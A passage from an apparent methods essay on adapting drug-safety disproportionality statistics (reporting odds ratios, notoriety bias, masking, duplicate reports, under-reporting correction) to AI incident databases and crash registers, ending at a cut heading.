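*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) presents the most similar method, a test for whether a single system harms some groups of people more than others. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use the system. If women make up 40% of a lender's applicants but 70% of those who report unfair refusals, they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75. To infer harm from this, the analyst must assume a limit on how unequal reporting could be. If women file at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average applicant, their true risk is at least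 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

Dai and colleagues tried their method on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, and it found groups that earlier research had identified as worse off. Unlike the ROR, the method requires the analyst to know who uses the system. A lender has that information about its applicants, but outsiders rarely know who uses a chatbot. The method relies on individuals reporting their own experiences, so Dai and colleagues exclude catalogues of notable events such as the AIID.

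The ROR also calls for caution because drug databases receive reports on individual patients, whereas an AIID entry may describe an incident that affected one person or thousands. Anyone calculating an ROR from the AIID should probably include only incidents that affected individual people in the table.

### Weakness types in AI software

The same table works for software flaws. The rows could be AI software and other software, and the columns could be one type of weakness and all others. Security researchers already label flaws using a standard catalogue of weakness types, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), so the flaws don't need to be classified again.

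*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) provides half of such a table. It collects 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related tools. Unsafe deserialization, in which a program loads an attacker's data in a way that can run the attacker's code, appears in 22 of them (7.5%), so a = 22 and b = 273.

We don't have the matching counts for other software, so we can't calculate an ROR. It would be above 1 if the weakness appeared in less than 7.5% of other advisories. An analyst would need to take those advisories from the same 13 months and apply the same inclusion rules. It would also be sensible to remove the 35 advisories that Shifat and colleagues found to concern packages unrelated to language models.

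Their data do allow a complete table of a different kind. They labelled each of 100 randomly sampled advisories from the relevant packages using a list of language-model risks by OWASP, a software security organisation. One category on the list is "excessive agency", which means giving a model more freedom or permissions than is safe. Another label, from the CWE, is command injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a command the computer runs.

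| | Command injection | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency | 8 | 12 |
| No excessive agency | 3 | 77 |

The PRR is 10.7 and the ROR is 17.1, with a 95% interval from 4.0 to 74. The association is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is highly uncertain because one cell contains only three advisories. The association may also be partly circular, because the annotators read each advisory before deciding whether a model had too much power, and a description of a model running an attacker's commands would naturally lead them to say yes.

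Another pair from the same sample shows why shrinkage is useful. The annotators labelled 44 advisories as supply-chain risks, including all nine with a closely related weakness, operating-system command injection. None of the other 56 advisories had that weakness, so c is zero and the ROR is infinite. The expected number is 3.96, which gives an IC of 1.09 and an IC025 of −0.05. Because the IC025 is below zero, the pair is not a signal by the usual threshold.

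For flaws, the ROR would cancel the effect of a general increase in searching for bugs in AI software, such as the one that followed OpenClaw's release, but not the effect of one finder with a specialised tool. Analysts should therefore also count the distinct finders in each cell.

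## How publicity, timing and comparators distort disproportionality

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) cancels out many differences in attention, but not extra attention to one type of harm from one system. In the invented database, 40 of the chatbot's 200 reports concern self-harm, compared with 5% of other systems' reports. If a lawsuit makes the chatbot notorious for self-harm, reports of that kind might triple to 120 with no change in how often the harm occurs:

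PRR = (120 / 280) / (90 / 1,800) = 0.429 / 0.05 = 8.6

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) was 4.0 before the publicity. The ROR triples from 4.75 to 14.25.

### Notoriety bias

People are more likely to notice and report a reaction if they have heard that the drug causes it, which drug-safety researchers call notoriety bias. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori et al., 2025) gives the example of autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Up to 1998, VigiBase held one report that mentioned both. In 1999, after a fraudulent paper claimed a link, there were 42, when 0.4 were expected. Autism also became disproportionately common in reports on other vaccines, although none of them causes it. Shrinkage offers little protection against this bias, because 42 is not a small count.

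Publicity doesn't always have this effect. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) compared reports to FAERS, the FDA's database, in the two quarters before and after each FDA safety alert. For 43 drugs, they could also make the comparison around a "sham alert", a date five quarters before the real one. Reports rose by at least 1% after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones, and by at least 50% after seven of each. The results were similar for 61 pairs of a drug and the reaction mentioned in its alert. Reports rose by at least 50% for 10 pairs after the real alert and for 14 after the sham one.

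The sham alerts are an imperfect control because they fall earlier in a drug's life, when its use may still be growing quickly. Over four quarters, reports of the specific pairs rose by a median of 59% after the sham alerts and fell by 5% after the real ones. An alert may also discourage prescriptions, so reports could stay flat even if each reaction became more likely to be reported. The researchers also excluded pairs with fewer than five reports in the quarter before the alert, where publicity could make the most difference. Most of them worked for a company that analysed FAERS data, so they had an interest in the database's reliability. The study is decent evidence that most alerts don't cause a large rise in reports, but some do. Hoffman and colleagues cite an Australian study in which the ROR for a sleeping drug rose after media coverage of its side effects.

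An evaluator who suspects notoriety bias should calculate the chatbot's ROR for each quarter and mark the dates of lawsuits and major news stories. If the ROR jumps after one of those dates, the evaluator should check when the newly reported harms happened. If 60 of the 80 extra self-harm reports describe events from before the lawsuit, most of the increase must come from better recording. Using only incidents recorded before the lawsuit avoids its effect but misses any later deterioration in the chatbot.

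### Reports from lawsuits

Lawsuits can also produce reports directly. VigiBase has 886 reports of anhedonia, or loss of pleasure, in people who took the chemotherapy drug docetaxel, against an expected 101. Fusaroli and colleagues found that 95% of these reports listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss, anxiety and pain. That combination appeared only six other times in the database, so the reports probably came from a single court case. Without those reports, 67 remained against an expected 97, and the signal disappeared.

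FDA officials measured how litigation affects signals across the whole FAERS database by searching it with and without the reports that came from litigation (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals*). Of 209,198 signals, 90% appeared in both searches and about 4% appeared only when the litigation reports were removed. The other 6% or so depended on those reports. The overall effect was modest, but it can be large for a single drug. Litigation produced 65% of the 27,918 reports on metoclopramide, a drug for slow digestion.

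It is less clear whether lawyers' advertisements prompt other people to file reports. *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting* (2020) analysed 412,901 reports on 28 groups of drugs over one year. According to Schachtman Law's *Lawsuit Industry Advertising Indirectly Stimulates Adverse Event Reporting*, a critical commentary, the study found that reporting was associated with FDA safety actions and Google searches but not with advertising. But if advertisements lead people to search for a drug, an analysis that includes searches could attribute the advertisements' effect to the searches.

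For a chatbot facing several lawsuits, an evaluator should record which law firm or court filing each incident came from, look for repeated wording, and recalculate the ROR without the largest cluster. The evaluator should still keep those incidents in the dataset, because a court filing may describe a real death that nobody had reported. A regulator should investigate such a death even if counting it makes comparisons with other chatbots unfair.

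### Masking

Publicity about a competitor can hide a signal. Suppose the two other systems in the invented database are a coding assistant, B, and a companion chatbot, C. Lawsuits against C then add 500 self-harm reports about it, while our chatbot's reports stay at 40 and 160.

| Comparison group | Self-harm | Other harm types | Our chatbot's PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C, before the lawsuits | 90 | 1,710 | 4.0 |
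| B and C, after the lawsuits | 590 | 1,710 | 0.78 |
| B only | 30 | 1,470 | 10 |
| C only, after the lawsuits | 560 | 240 | 0.29 |

After the lawsuits, self-harm makes up 26% of the other systems' reports, so our chatbot's 20% no longer stands out. This effect, called masking, can also happen within a single product, because a surge in self-harm reports about C reduces the share of C's reports that concern anything else.

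For seven years, masking seems to have hidden a signal linking the antidepressant venlafaxine to rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle. Statins, a well-known cause, now account for 43% of the rhabdomyolysis reports in VigiBase. In an ordinary analysis, the venlafaxine signal appears only in 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the reports of rhabdomyolysis with statins, it appeared in 2003, with 14 reports against an expected 6.

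Removing the dominant system can reveal a hidden signal but may misstate its size. In the table, removing C raises the PRR to 10, well above the original 4.0, because the only system left for comparison is a coding assistant whose conversations rarely involve self-harm. Removing only C's self-harm reports, as the researchers did with statins, gives 11.6. Removing just the 500 lawsuit reports would be better, if the evaluator can identify them. To check for masking, an evaluator should leave out each large system in turn and see how much the PRR changes.

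### Choosing a narrower comparison

Comparing our chatbot with a coding assistant is unfair if our chatbot is also a companion. One remedy is to stratify the reports, dividing them into similar groups and analysing each separately. For example, VigiBase has 36 reports of stunted growth with the polio vaccine, against an expected 11. But children receive the vaccine at the age when doctors tend to notice growth problems. Among children from 28 days to 2 years old, Fusaroli and colleagues found 34 reports against an expected 31, which is not a signal.

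A related remedy is a restricted comparator, which means comparing a product only with others that serve a similar purpose. Before the lawsuits, our chatbot and C had the same mix of reports, so this comparison would have shown nothing unusual for a companion.

But after the lawsuits, the same comparison gives a PRR of 0.29, which makes the masking worse. Something similar happened with reports of anaemia in patients given tisagenlecleucel, a leukaemia treatment. The full database had 70 such reports against an expected 23. Because leukaemia itself causes anaemia, the comparison was then restricted to patients with leukaemia, which left 33 reports against an expected 36. However, a third of the reports in the new comparison group involved three other drugs associated with anaemia, so the restriction reduced the bias from the disease but increased the masking. An evaluator should therefore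 check which systems dominate the comparison group after narrowing it.

Keeping only serious reports can also hide a real harm. Pembrolizumab, a cancer drug known to damage the heart, had 359 reports of heart failure against an expected 152. Among reports classified as serious, it had 261, fewer than the expected 291. Reports on cancer patients are often classified as serious whatever the reaction, so the restriction removed relatively few of pembrolizumab's reports of other problems. The same could happen to a companion chatbot with many vulnerable users if an evaluator kept only incidents that led to hospital treatment. It is safer to divide systems by features that exist before any harm occurs, such as their purpose and the age of their users.

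Sometimes a real problem doesn't show up under any of these adjustments. Montelukast, an asthma drug, has fewer reports of sensitivity to sunlight than expected (31 against 37). Yet in 2009 the centre that runs VigiBase identified a signal for this reaction from 16 cases. In four of them the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of those it returned when the patient took it again. An evaluator with a good transcript of a harmful conversation could similarly replay it with a suspect feature turned off and then on again.

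### New products and the Weber effect

In 1984, J. C. P. Weber found that UK reports on seven anti-inflammatory drugs peaked around the end of a drug's second year on the market, then declined. Later researchers called this the Weber effect and often assumed that it applied to drugs in general. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) points out that UK guidelines at the time of Weber's study told doctors to pay special attention to drugs in their first two years.

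Researchers tested whether adverse event reports about a drug decline after its second year, using 334,984 reports on 62 drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2010. On average, quarterly reports rose for about three quarters and then stayed roughly level until the end of the fourth year. Of the 42 drugs with enough data to check, only six showed a statistically significant decline. But the researchers had no figures on how much the drugs were used, and if use was growing while reports stayed level, reports per patient were falling.

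Arora, Jalali and Vohora (2017), in *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs*, partly addressed this gap. They studied 15 cancer drugs for five years after approval, and none followed Weber's pattern exactly. For seven of the drugs, they estimated units sold from revenue and prices. Reports per unit peaked in the second year for only one drug, and for most they fell that year. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that attention per use may be highest right after launch, even when total reports are still rising. *Diverging Safety Signals*, a study of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, found the Weber effect for one of them. The two-year peak therefore has little support as a general rule.

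Official attention to new drugs doesn't necessarily cause a sudden rise in reports. In *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020) compared monthly reports for 11 substances in the year before and the year after European regulators put them on a list for extra monitoring. No substance had an immediate jump in reports. Reporting did increase gradually, but growing use of the drugs could also have caused that.

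A burst of attention at launch distorts the ROR only if it favours some harms over others. Weber observed that the later decline in reports came from mild reactions, while reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, journalists will report many trivial mistakes in a new model's first months and then lose interest in them. If our chatbot's other reports fell from 160 to 80 for this reason while its self-harm reports stayed at 40, its PRR would rise from 4.0 to 6.7, and it would look worse than a newer model with the same problems.

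To check for this, an evaluator should plot serious and minor incidents separately by months since launch, then compare two models over the same months after launch. Scrutiny of AI also changes from year to year, as the comparison of LangChain and OpenClaw illustrated, so comparing the models over the same calendar months is also useful. If the two comparisons give very different results, the ROR depends too much on timing for the evaluator to infer much about the models from it.

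### Duplicate reports and changing names

A patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may each report the same reaction. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*, a research review, cites an estimate that 2.5% of VigiBase reports from 2000 to 2010 were duplicates, though the estimate covers only the half with enough information to check. The rate was 5% for deaths and 11% for cases from published articles. Several manufacturers may submit the same published case, and *The Association Between Statin Drugs and Rhabdomyolysis* warns that one patient can have between two and ten records as a result. That study excluded all such reports.

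Removing duplicates by case number is easy but incomplete. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, a study of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, started with 21.6 million FAERS records from 2009 to 2025 and removed 3.4 million (16%) by keeping one record per case number. This wouldn't catch two reports of the same patient under different case numbers. Such reports are hard to match because duplicates often disagree on key details, as *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* found in FAERS.

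Repeated entries for a single news story, which are common in AIM, can create a false signal. For example, if one of a system's 20 incidents is about self-harm, its self-harm share is 5%. If other systems have the same share, its PRR is 1.0. But if the database lists the self-harm story ten times, the system has 10 self-harm entries out of 29 and a PRR of 6.9. The information component (IC) also gives a false signal, with a lower limit of 1.25, well above the usual threshold of 0, because its formula counts the ten entries as ten separate events.

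An evaluator should merge entries that match on system, date, place and people involved, then leave out the most heavily covered event and recalculate disproportionality. If the signal disappears, it depended on that event.

Product names can create the opposite problem by spreading one system's incidents across several names. If our chatbot changed its name halfway through the period, an analyst might count it as two products, each with 20 self-harm reports and 80 others. Each would then be part of the other's comparison group, and both PRRs would fall from 4.0 to about 3.5. A less popular product might not reach the minimum of three reports under either name.

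Drug researchers have the same difficulty with names for reactions. Fusaroli and colleagues searched for "respiratory tract infection" with tisagenlecleucel and found 3 reports against an expected 2. When they included related terms such as pneumonia, they found 109 against an expected 83, which is a signal. Broader terms can also hide a problem. The psoriasis drug efalizumab showed a signal for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a specific kind of nerve damage, but not for nerve damage in general.

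For AI, an evaluator should keep a dated list of each product's names and model versions, and calculate the reporting odds ratio for the product as a whole and for each version. If a signal appears only when the versions are combined, each version may have had too few reports to show it. If it appears in only one version, the developer may have introduced the problem in that version or fixed it in the next.

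### Comparing and ranking drugs

Michel, Scosyrev and colleagues (2017), in *Can Disproportionality Analysis of Post-marketing Case Reports be Used for Comparison*, conclude that comparing the RORs of several drugs can only suggest hypotheses, not show which drug to recommend, because the measures lack a denominator, suffer from severe reporting bias and don't adjust for differences between patients. They acknowledge the case for such comparisons, which is that clinical trials are usually too small to detect rare reactions, while report databases cover large numbers of drugs and reactions.

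Even if every harm were reported, disproportionality could rank systems incorrectly because it compares shares of incidents rather than rates per use. Suppose that per million uses, chatbot X causes 2 self-harm incidents and 2 others, while chatbot Y causes 6 self-harm incidents and 54 others. Self-harm makes up half of X's incidents and a tenth of Y's, so X would rank as worse for self-harm even though Y causes three times as many self-harm incidents per use.

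*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review of the methods, also rejects ranking drugs by risk in this way, except where researchers have good data on drug use or, for vaccines, on how common the reaction normally is. It cites an examination of 100 published studies, many of which overstated the evidence for causation or used the results to compare drugs' safety. The comparison of propylthiouracil and methimazole was more convincing than most because the two drugs' patients were similar.

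*The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Hauben and Khouri, 2024) introduced READUS-PV, a guideline to improve how researchers report these analyses. It has 32 recommendations for the main text of a paper and 12 for the abstract. Under the guideline, researchers should identify the database, explain how they prepared the data and handled duplicates, and define the drugs and reactions they searched for. They should also state their comparison group, statistical measure and threshold for a signal, and discuss the biases that could explain the result.

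According to *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on the READUS-PV checklist, which covers how to report an analysis but not how to conduct one. A paper could follow every recommendation and still use a bad comparison group. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* adds that nobody has yet shown that the checklist reduces false positives. It does make some weaknesses easier to spot. The study of diabetes and weight-loss drugs followed the checklist and described its rule for removing duplicates, so readers can see which duplicates the rule would miss. Anyone who publishes an ROR for an AI system should provide the same details, along with the product names and versions they combined and the dates of any lawsuits or major publicity.

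## Correcting counts for unequal detection

Disproportionality analysis can't provide a harm rate. Dividing counts by exposure gives one, but it still depends on how much of each system's harm gets into the database. To correct for this, an analyst also has to estimate the probability that a harm is recorded and divide by it.

### Hospitals that scan more find more clots

A rate can mislead even when the exposure is known. US hospitals publish how many of their surgical patients develop a blood clot in a vein. Some clots cause no obvious symptoms, so a hospital that scans more patients tends to find more clots. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, tested whether this distorts the published figures. They collected data on the characteristics of 2,838 hospitals and how reliably each gave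 preventive treatment. They then used insurance claims for 954,926 surgical discharges from 2,786 hospitals to calculate how often each scanned for clots and how often it found them.

| | Quarter of hospitals that scanned least | Quarter that scanned most | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 | 5.2 |
| Clots found per 1,000 patients | 5.0 | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| Clots found per 100 scans | 16 | 8 | 0.5 |

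Causation could also run the other way, because a hospital whose patients have more clots has more symptoms to investigate. The researchers adjusted the clot rates for patients' risk, and another finding also counts against this explanation. Hospitals with the highest quality scores, based on size, accreditations and quality programmes, gave preventive treatment slightly more often than those with the lowest scores (95.5% against 93.3%), yet reported more clots (6.4 per 1,000 patients against 4.8). Better prevention should not cause clots, so the most likely reason is that these hospitals looked harder for them, although the risk adjustment may have missed some differences between patients.

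Dividing the number of clots found by the number of scans would overcorrect, making the hospitals that scanned most look twice as good as those that scanned least. Doctors presumably scan the patients with the clearest symptoms first, so each additional scan is less likely to find a clot. A fair correction would instead divide by the probability that a hospital finds a clot when a patient has one, which rises more slowly than the number of scans.

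### Why counts can't correct themselves

In the simplest model, the number of recorded events for a system follows a Poisson distribution with mean

μ = E × r × p

where E is exposure, r is the harm rate and p is the recording probability. The probability of getting exactly z records is e^(−μ) × μ^z / z!, so r and p affect it only through their product. For system A in the running example, with 100 million uses and 60 records, all of these combinations fit equally well:

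| Harm rate per million uses | Recording probability | Expected records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 60 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 60 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 60 |

Doubling the harm rate and halving the recording probability leaves the expected count unchanged. Statisticians call such quantities non-identifiable.

*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) builds the same model in two steps. The true number of events is Poisson with mean E × r, and each event independently enters the records with probability p. The number of unrecorded events is then also Poisson, with mean E × r × (1 − p). If we knew that A's harm rate was 2 per million and its recording probability 0.30, we would expect 140 unrecorded harms, with a standard deviation of about 12. Replacing the Poisson distribution with one that allows for clustering doesn't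 separate r from p, because the mean recorded count is still E × r × p.

### Where outside information can come from

The most direct remedy is to check a sample completely. Suppose auditors investigate a group of organisations that use system A and find 50 harmful events, 15 of which are in the database. The estimated recording probability is 15/50 = 0.30, with a 95% interval from about 0.19 to 0.44. The auditors must find the events without relying on the news or the database. Otherwise they will mostly find harms that are already on record, and their estimate will be too high.

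Checking a random sample of uses is impractical when harm is rare. At 2 harms per million uses, reviewers would have to examine 25 million uses of A to find 50. Companies can narrow the search with internal records. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends both partnerships that give researchers access to deployers' audit data and logs of near misses that someone caught before they did damage. But legal risk makes companies reluctant to share such records.

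A mandatory register offers a similar check without a special investigation. If companies must report every event of a certain kind, the register should contain nearly all of them. An analyst can use the register's counts directly or measure what share of its events also appear in a news-based database. Applying that share to harms that are harder to notice, such as a credit model's unfair rejections, would be risky.

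With equal audits, the analyst doesn't need to know the recording probability. Suppose one team gives both systems the same tasks and spends the same time on each system. If the team misses the same share of each system's harms, the ratio of the two counts will still be correct. This works best when harm is common. In the estimates for chatbots and self-harm, between 8% and 60% of the relevant conversations went badly, so a few hundred conversations per chatbot would be enough to show a large difference. But the results apply to the test tasks, which may not resemble ordinary use, and the comparison is unfair if the auditors' methods suit one system better than the other.

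Some outcomes are so severe that people rarely miss them. Suppose A's 200 harmful events include 50 severe ones, of which the database records 90%, and 150 mild ones, of which it records 10%. That gives 45 + 15 = 60 records. Comparing only severe events between systems would remove most of the detection bias, but it would ignore three quarters of the harmful events. An analyst who divided all 60 records by 0.90 would badly underestimate the total, getting 67 harmful events instead of 200.

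Counts of the most severe outcomes are also very small. If one harm in a hundred is fatal, A and B have two deaths each. B's death rate per use is five times A's, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.7 to about 35. People may also miss an AI system's part in a death, even though the death itself rarely goes unnoticed.

If none of these checks is available, an analyst can use an informed prior, which is a range of plausible values for p based on other evidence. Stoner and colleagues did this for tuberculosis in Brazil. The World Health Organization had estimated that the country's surveillance system detected 91% of cases in 2012, 84% in 2013 and 87% in 2014. The researchers turned these estimates into a prior centred on about 88%, with a 95% range from roughly 70% to 96%. They made the range wider than the estimates implied because their simulations showed that a narrow prior centred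 on the wrong value produces intervals that too often miss the true value.

For AI incidents, a prior would have to be much wider. Suppose experts put A's recording probability between 0.1 and 0.5 and B's between 0.03 and 0.3. A's harm rate would then be between 1.2 and 6 per million uses, and B's between 3.3 and 33. The counts can't narrow these ranges, so their width comes mostly from the experts' uncertainty. In Stoner and colleagues' simulations, adding some completely recorded counts reduced the error more than tightening the prior did.

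An analyst who is unwilling to guess can calculate bounds instead. Srivastava and Sah note that the AIID favours highly visible events, and suggest a method by the economist Charles Manski in which the bounds widen as the possible share of unreported incidents grows. In the running example, B's recorded rate is 1.67 times A's. If up to half of each system's harms could be missing, the true ratio is between 0.8 and 3.3. If up to 90% could be missing, it is between 0.17 and 17. Only the second range contains the true ratio of 5, and it is too wide to be much use to a buyer.

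### Correcting the running example

With the true recording probabilities, the correction is a single division:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rate per million uses | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Recording probability | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Corrected harm rate per million uses | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Estimated harmful events | 200 | 200 |

If we knew both probabilities exactly, the fivefold ratio would have a 95% interval from 3.0 to 8.3, because of chance variation in the counts. In practice, they would come from something like the audit described above. Suppose the audits found 15 of A's 50 harmful events in the database and 5 of B's 50. Each audit adds a term (1 − p) / m to the variance of the logarithm of the ratio, where m is the number of audited events that were in the database:

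standard error = √(1/60 + 1/20 + 0.7/15 + 0.9/5) = 0.54

The interval is now 1.7 to 14. If we also allow for clustering, using the factor of 1.85 from the deepfake model, it becomes 1.6 to 16. B is very probably more dangerous, but we know only roughly by how much.

The largest term is 0.9/5, which comes from the five matches in B's audit. Auditing 200 of B's harmful events instead of 50, and finding 20 in the database, would narrow the interval from 1.7–14 to 2.3–11. Collecting ten times as many incident records would narrow it only to 1.9–13. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore spend it on a larger audit of B.

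### News-based counts and California's crash register

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where researchers can compare the AIID with a mandatory register. Companies that test such cars on public roads in California must report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their mileage every year, and they face penalties if they don't comply. Abraham and colleagues compared the DMV's monthly collision counts with the AIID's incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions.

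The two series had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they had no linear relationship. Late reporting explains little of the low correlation. When the researchers shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the highest correlation was 0.199, with the AIID two months behind, and it was not statistically significant.

They also used the counts to sort each month into one of six phases, which include "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the possible agreement beyond chance:

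κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Some disagreement was unavoidable, because the AIID had no incidents in 46 of the months and the DMV had no months in the corresponding phase. Of the other 39 months, 13 matched, compared with about 8 expected by chance. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper counts 85 shared months, but there are only 74 between the dates it gives.

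A separate test for shifts in the level of each series found three in the AIID and five in the DMV data. Two of the shifts coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024. The other three DMV shifts, in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023, had no match in the AIID. The researchers think these three probably reflect changes in testing during the pandemic and the suspension of operations by Cruise, a robotaxi company.

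A database that records few events would not correlate perfectly with a register, even if its recording probability never changed. Suppose a register averages 10 collisions a month with a standard deviation of 5, and a database records a random 8% of them. The expected correlation between their monthly counts is only about 0.42, because chance causes most of the variation in the database's small counts. The observed correlation of 0.123 is still well below that.

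The sources cover different events, which may explain some of the gap. The DMV register includes minor collisions that no newspaper would report. The AIID's self-driving incidents include some outside California and some involving Teslas with a human supervising, and the researchers mention removing these only in a later part of their analysis. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the AIID can't track California's collisions from month to month, but it doesn't show that the AIID misses serious crashes. Dividing each month's AIID count by an average recording probability would give a poor estimate of that month's collisions. Totals over several years might be more reliable.

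The researchers used the DMV's mileage data to calculate an incident rate for December 2020 to November 2024. The number of incidents was almost flat, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. They interpret this as a sign that growing deployment, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.065 a month to a rise of about 0.019, so the data are compatible with a rate that improved, stayed the same or got somewhat worse.

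Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can still learn from the AIID by reading the individual entries. They used the locations and companies involved to identify Waymo's arrival on California's roads in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022, and its withdrawal after a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. They already knew the industry's history, so this was not a blind test. Reading the entries this way also shows when exposure changed, but not how often the cars crashed per mile.

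### Gaps in a mandatory register

A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that every incident is recorded. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required named companies to report certain crashes nationwide since 2021. NHTSA publishes the reports with a long list of warnings.

Telemetry, the data that a car sends back to its manufacturer, matters most. A company does not have to report a crash until it learns of it. Self-driving cars generally have many sensors and send detailed data quickly. Cars with driver assistance, in which a person must keep watching the road, usually belong to private owners, and some transmit very little. Their manufacturers may not hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes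 than one without it simply because it learns of more of them. It also warns against assuming that the data are statistically representative of all crashes.

Suppose two brands of car each have 100 reportable crashes over the same number of miles. One brand detects and reports 95 of them through telemetry, while the other learns of 40 from its customers and reports those. Dividing reported crashes by miles would make the first brand look more than twice as dangerous. To correct this, an analyst could sample police reports of crashes in which driver assistance was on, then check how many of those crashes each brand had reported.

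NHTSA doesn't require companies to submit their fleet sizes or mileage, and it doesn't adjust the crash counts for either. The reporting rules also differ by type of system. Companies must report a crash with driver assistance only if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. For self-driving cars, they must also report some crashes that only damage property, so comparing the two totals would be unfair to self-driving cars. In June 2025, NHTSA introduced a minimum amount of property damage for the less severe crashes, so a fall in reports after that date could reflect the new rule. NHTSA also warns that several reports can describe the same crash, and it provides an identifier to help analysts group them.

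Comparisons between self-driving companies are easier to defend because these companies all tend to have good telemetry. The analyst still has to find the mileage elsewhere.

### Estimating harm and under-reporting together

An analyst with data on many places or products can try to explain differences in harm and differences in recording at the same time. Stoner and colleagues' model has one equation for each:

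log(expected true events) = log(exposure) + α₀ + α₁x

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁w

Here x affects how often the event happens, and w affects whether anyone records it. The second equation uses the logarithm of the odds so that p stays between 0 and 1. The full model allows several predictors in each equation and adds random variation between places.

The tuberculosis model used the population of each of 557 Brazilian regions as the exposure. It predicted disease from unemployment, urbanisation, crowded housing and the indigenous share of the population. It predicted recording from the share of patients who began treatment within a day, which the researchers took as a sign of a well-resourced local programme. They estimated that a case was about two thirds as likely to be recorded in regions where fewer than 10% of patients started treatment that quickly as in regions where more than 90% did.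 They also estimated that potentially tens of thousands of cases went unrecorded nationwide each year.

These results still depend on the outside estimates from the World Health Organization. The predictors can show that one region records a larger share of its cases than another, but the overall level of recording comes mainly from the prior. However, in a simulation with a true recording probability of 50% and a prior centred on 65%, the model's estimate moved toward the true value. This is probably because p can't exceed 1, so the effect of w must flatten as p gets high, and this flattening provides some information about the overall level.

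AI databases would get much less of this help. When p is small, log[p / (1 − p)] is almost the same as log(p), and the two equations combine into one:

log(expected records) ≈ log(exposure) + (α₀ + β₀) + α₁x + β₁w

Only the sum of α₀ and β₀ affects the expected count, so a high harm rate with poor recording is again indistinguishable from a low rate with good recording. The predictors x and w also enter in the same way, so the analyst can't determine from the data whether a predictor affects the harm or the recording, and has to decide.

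Stoner and colleagues used simulated data to test what happens when predictors are put in the wrong equations. When they swapped the two predictors, the model estimated the true counts worse than a model with no predictors. A weak predictor in the right equation did much less damage, making the estimates less precise but not systematically wrong. They suggest leaving a predictor out when there is substantial doubt about which equation it belongs in.

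Measures of attention to AI, such as the number of Google searches or news stories about a product, have a serious flaw as predictors of recording because they can rise in response to harm itself. Suppose a chatbot's harms double from 1,000 to 2,000 a year while the probability that each is recorded stays at 0.10, so records rise from 100 to 200. Searches also double as users and journalists react to the extra harm. A model that uses searches to predict the recording probability would estimate that it had risen to 0.20 and that there were 1,000 harms in both years, missing the real increase. The data would look the same if a celebrity's lawsuit had doubled both searches and the recording probability while harm stayed constant, but in that case the model's estimate would be correct.

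Abraham and colleagues' deepfake analysis carries this risk because it adjusts for search interest in "deepfake", which may rise after a wave of actual scams. They made no such adjustment for self-driving cars, arguing that bursts of media attention after fatal crashes are brief and don't systematically bias reporting.

A better predictor affects how much harm is recorded but isn't itself affected by harm. Examples might include the hours a database's editors work or the date a legal reporting duty begins. Entries from Kosovo rose because the AIID's lead editor decided to search through older stories from there, a decision we can identify and date. But few predictors are certain to affect only recording. Prompt treatment for tuberculosis may indicate a good surveillance programme, but it can also stop patients from infecting others, so it could belong in both of Stoner and colleagues' equations.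 They also estimated lower rates of disease in the areas with the most crowded housing, and acknowledge that this may reflect additional under-reporting that their model didn't capture.

### CVE records per finder

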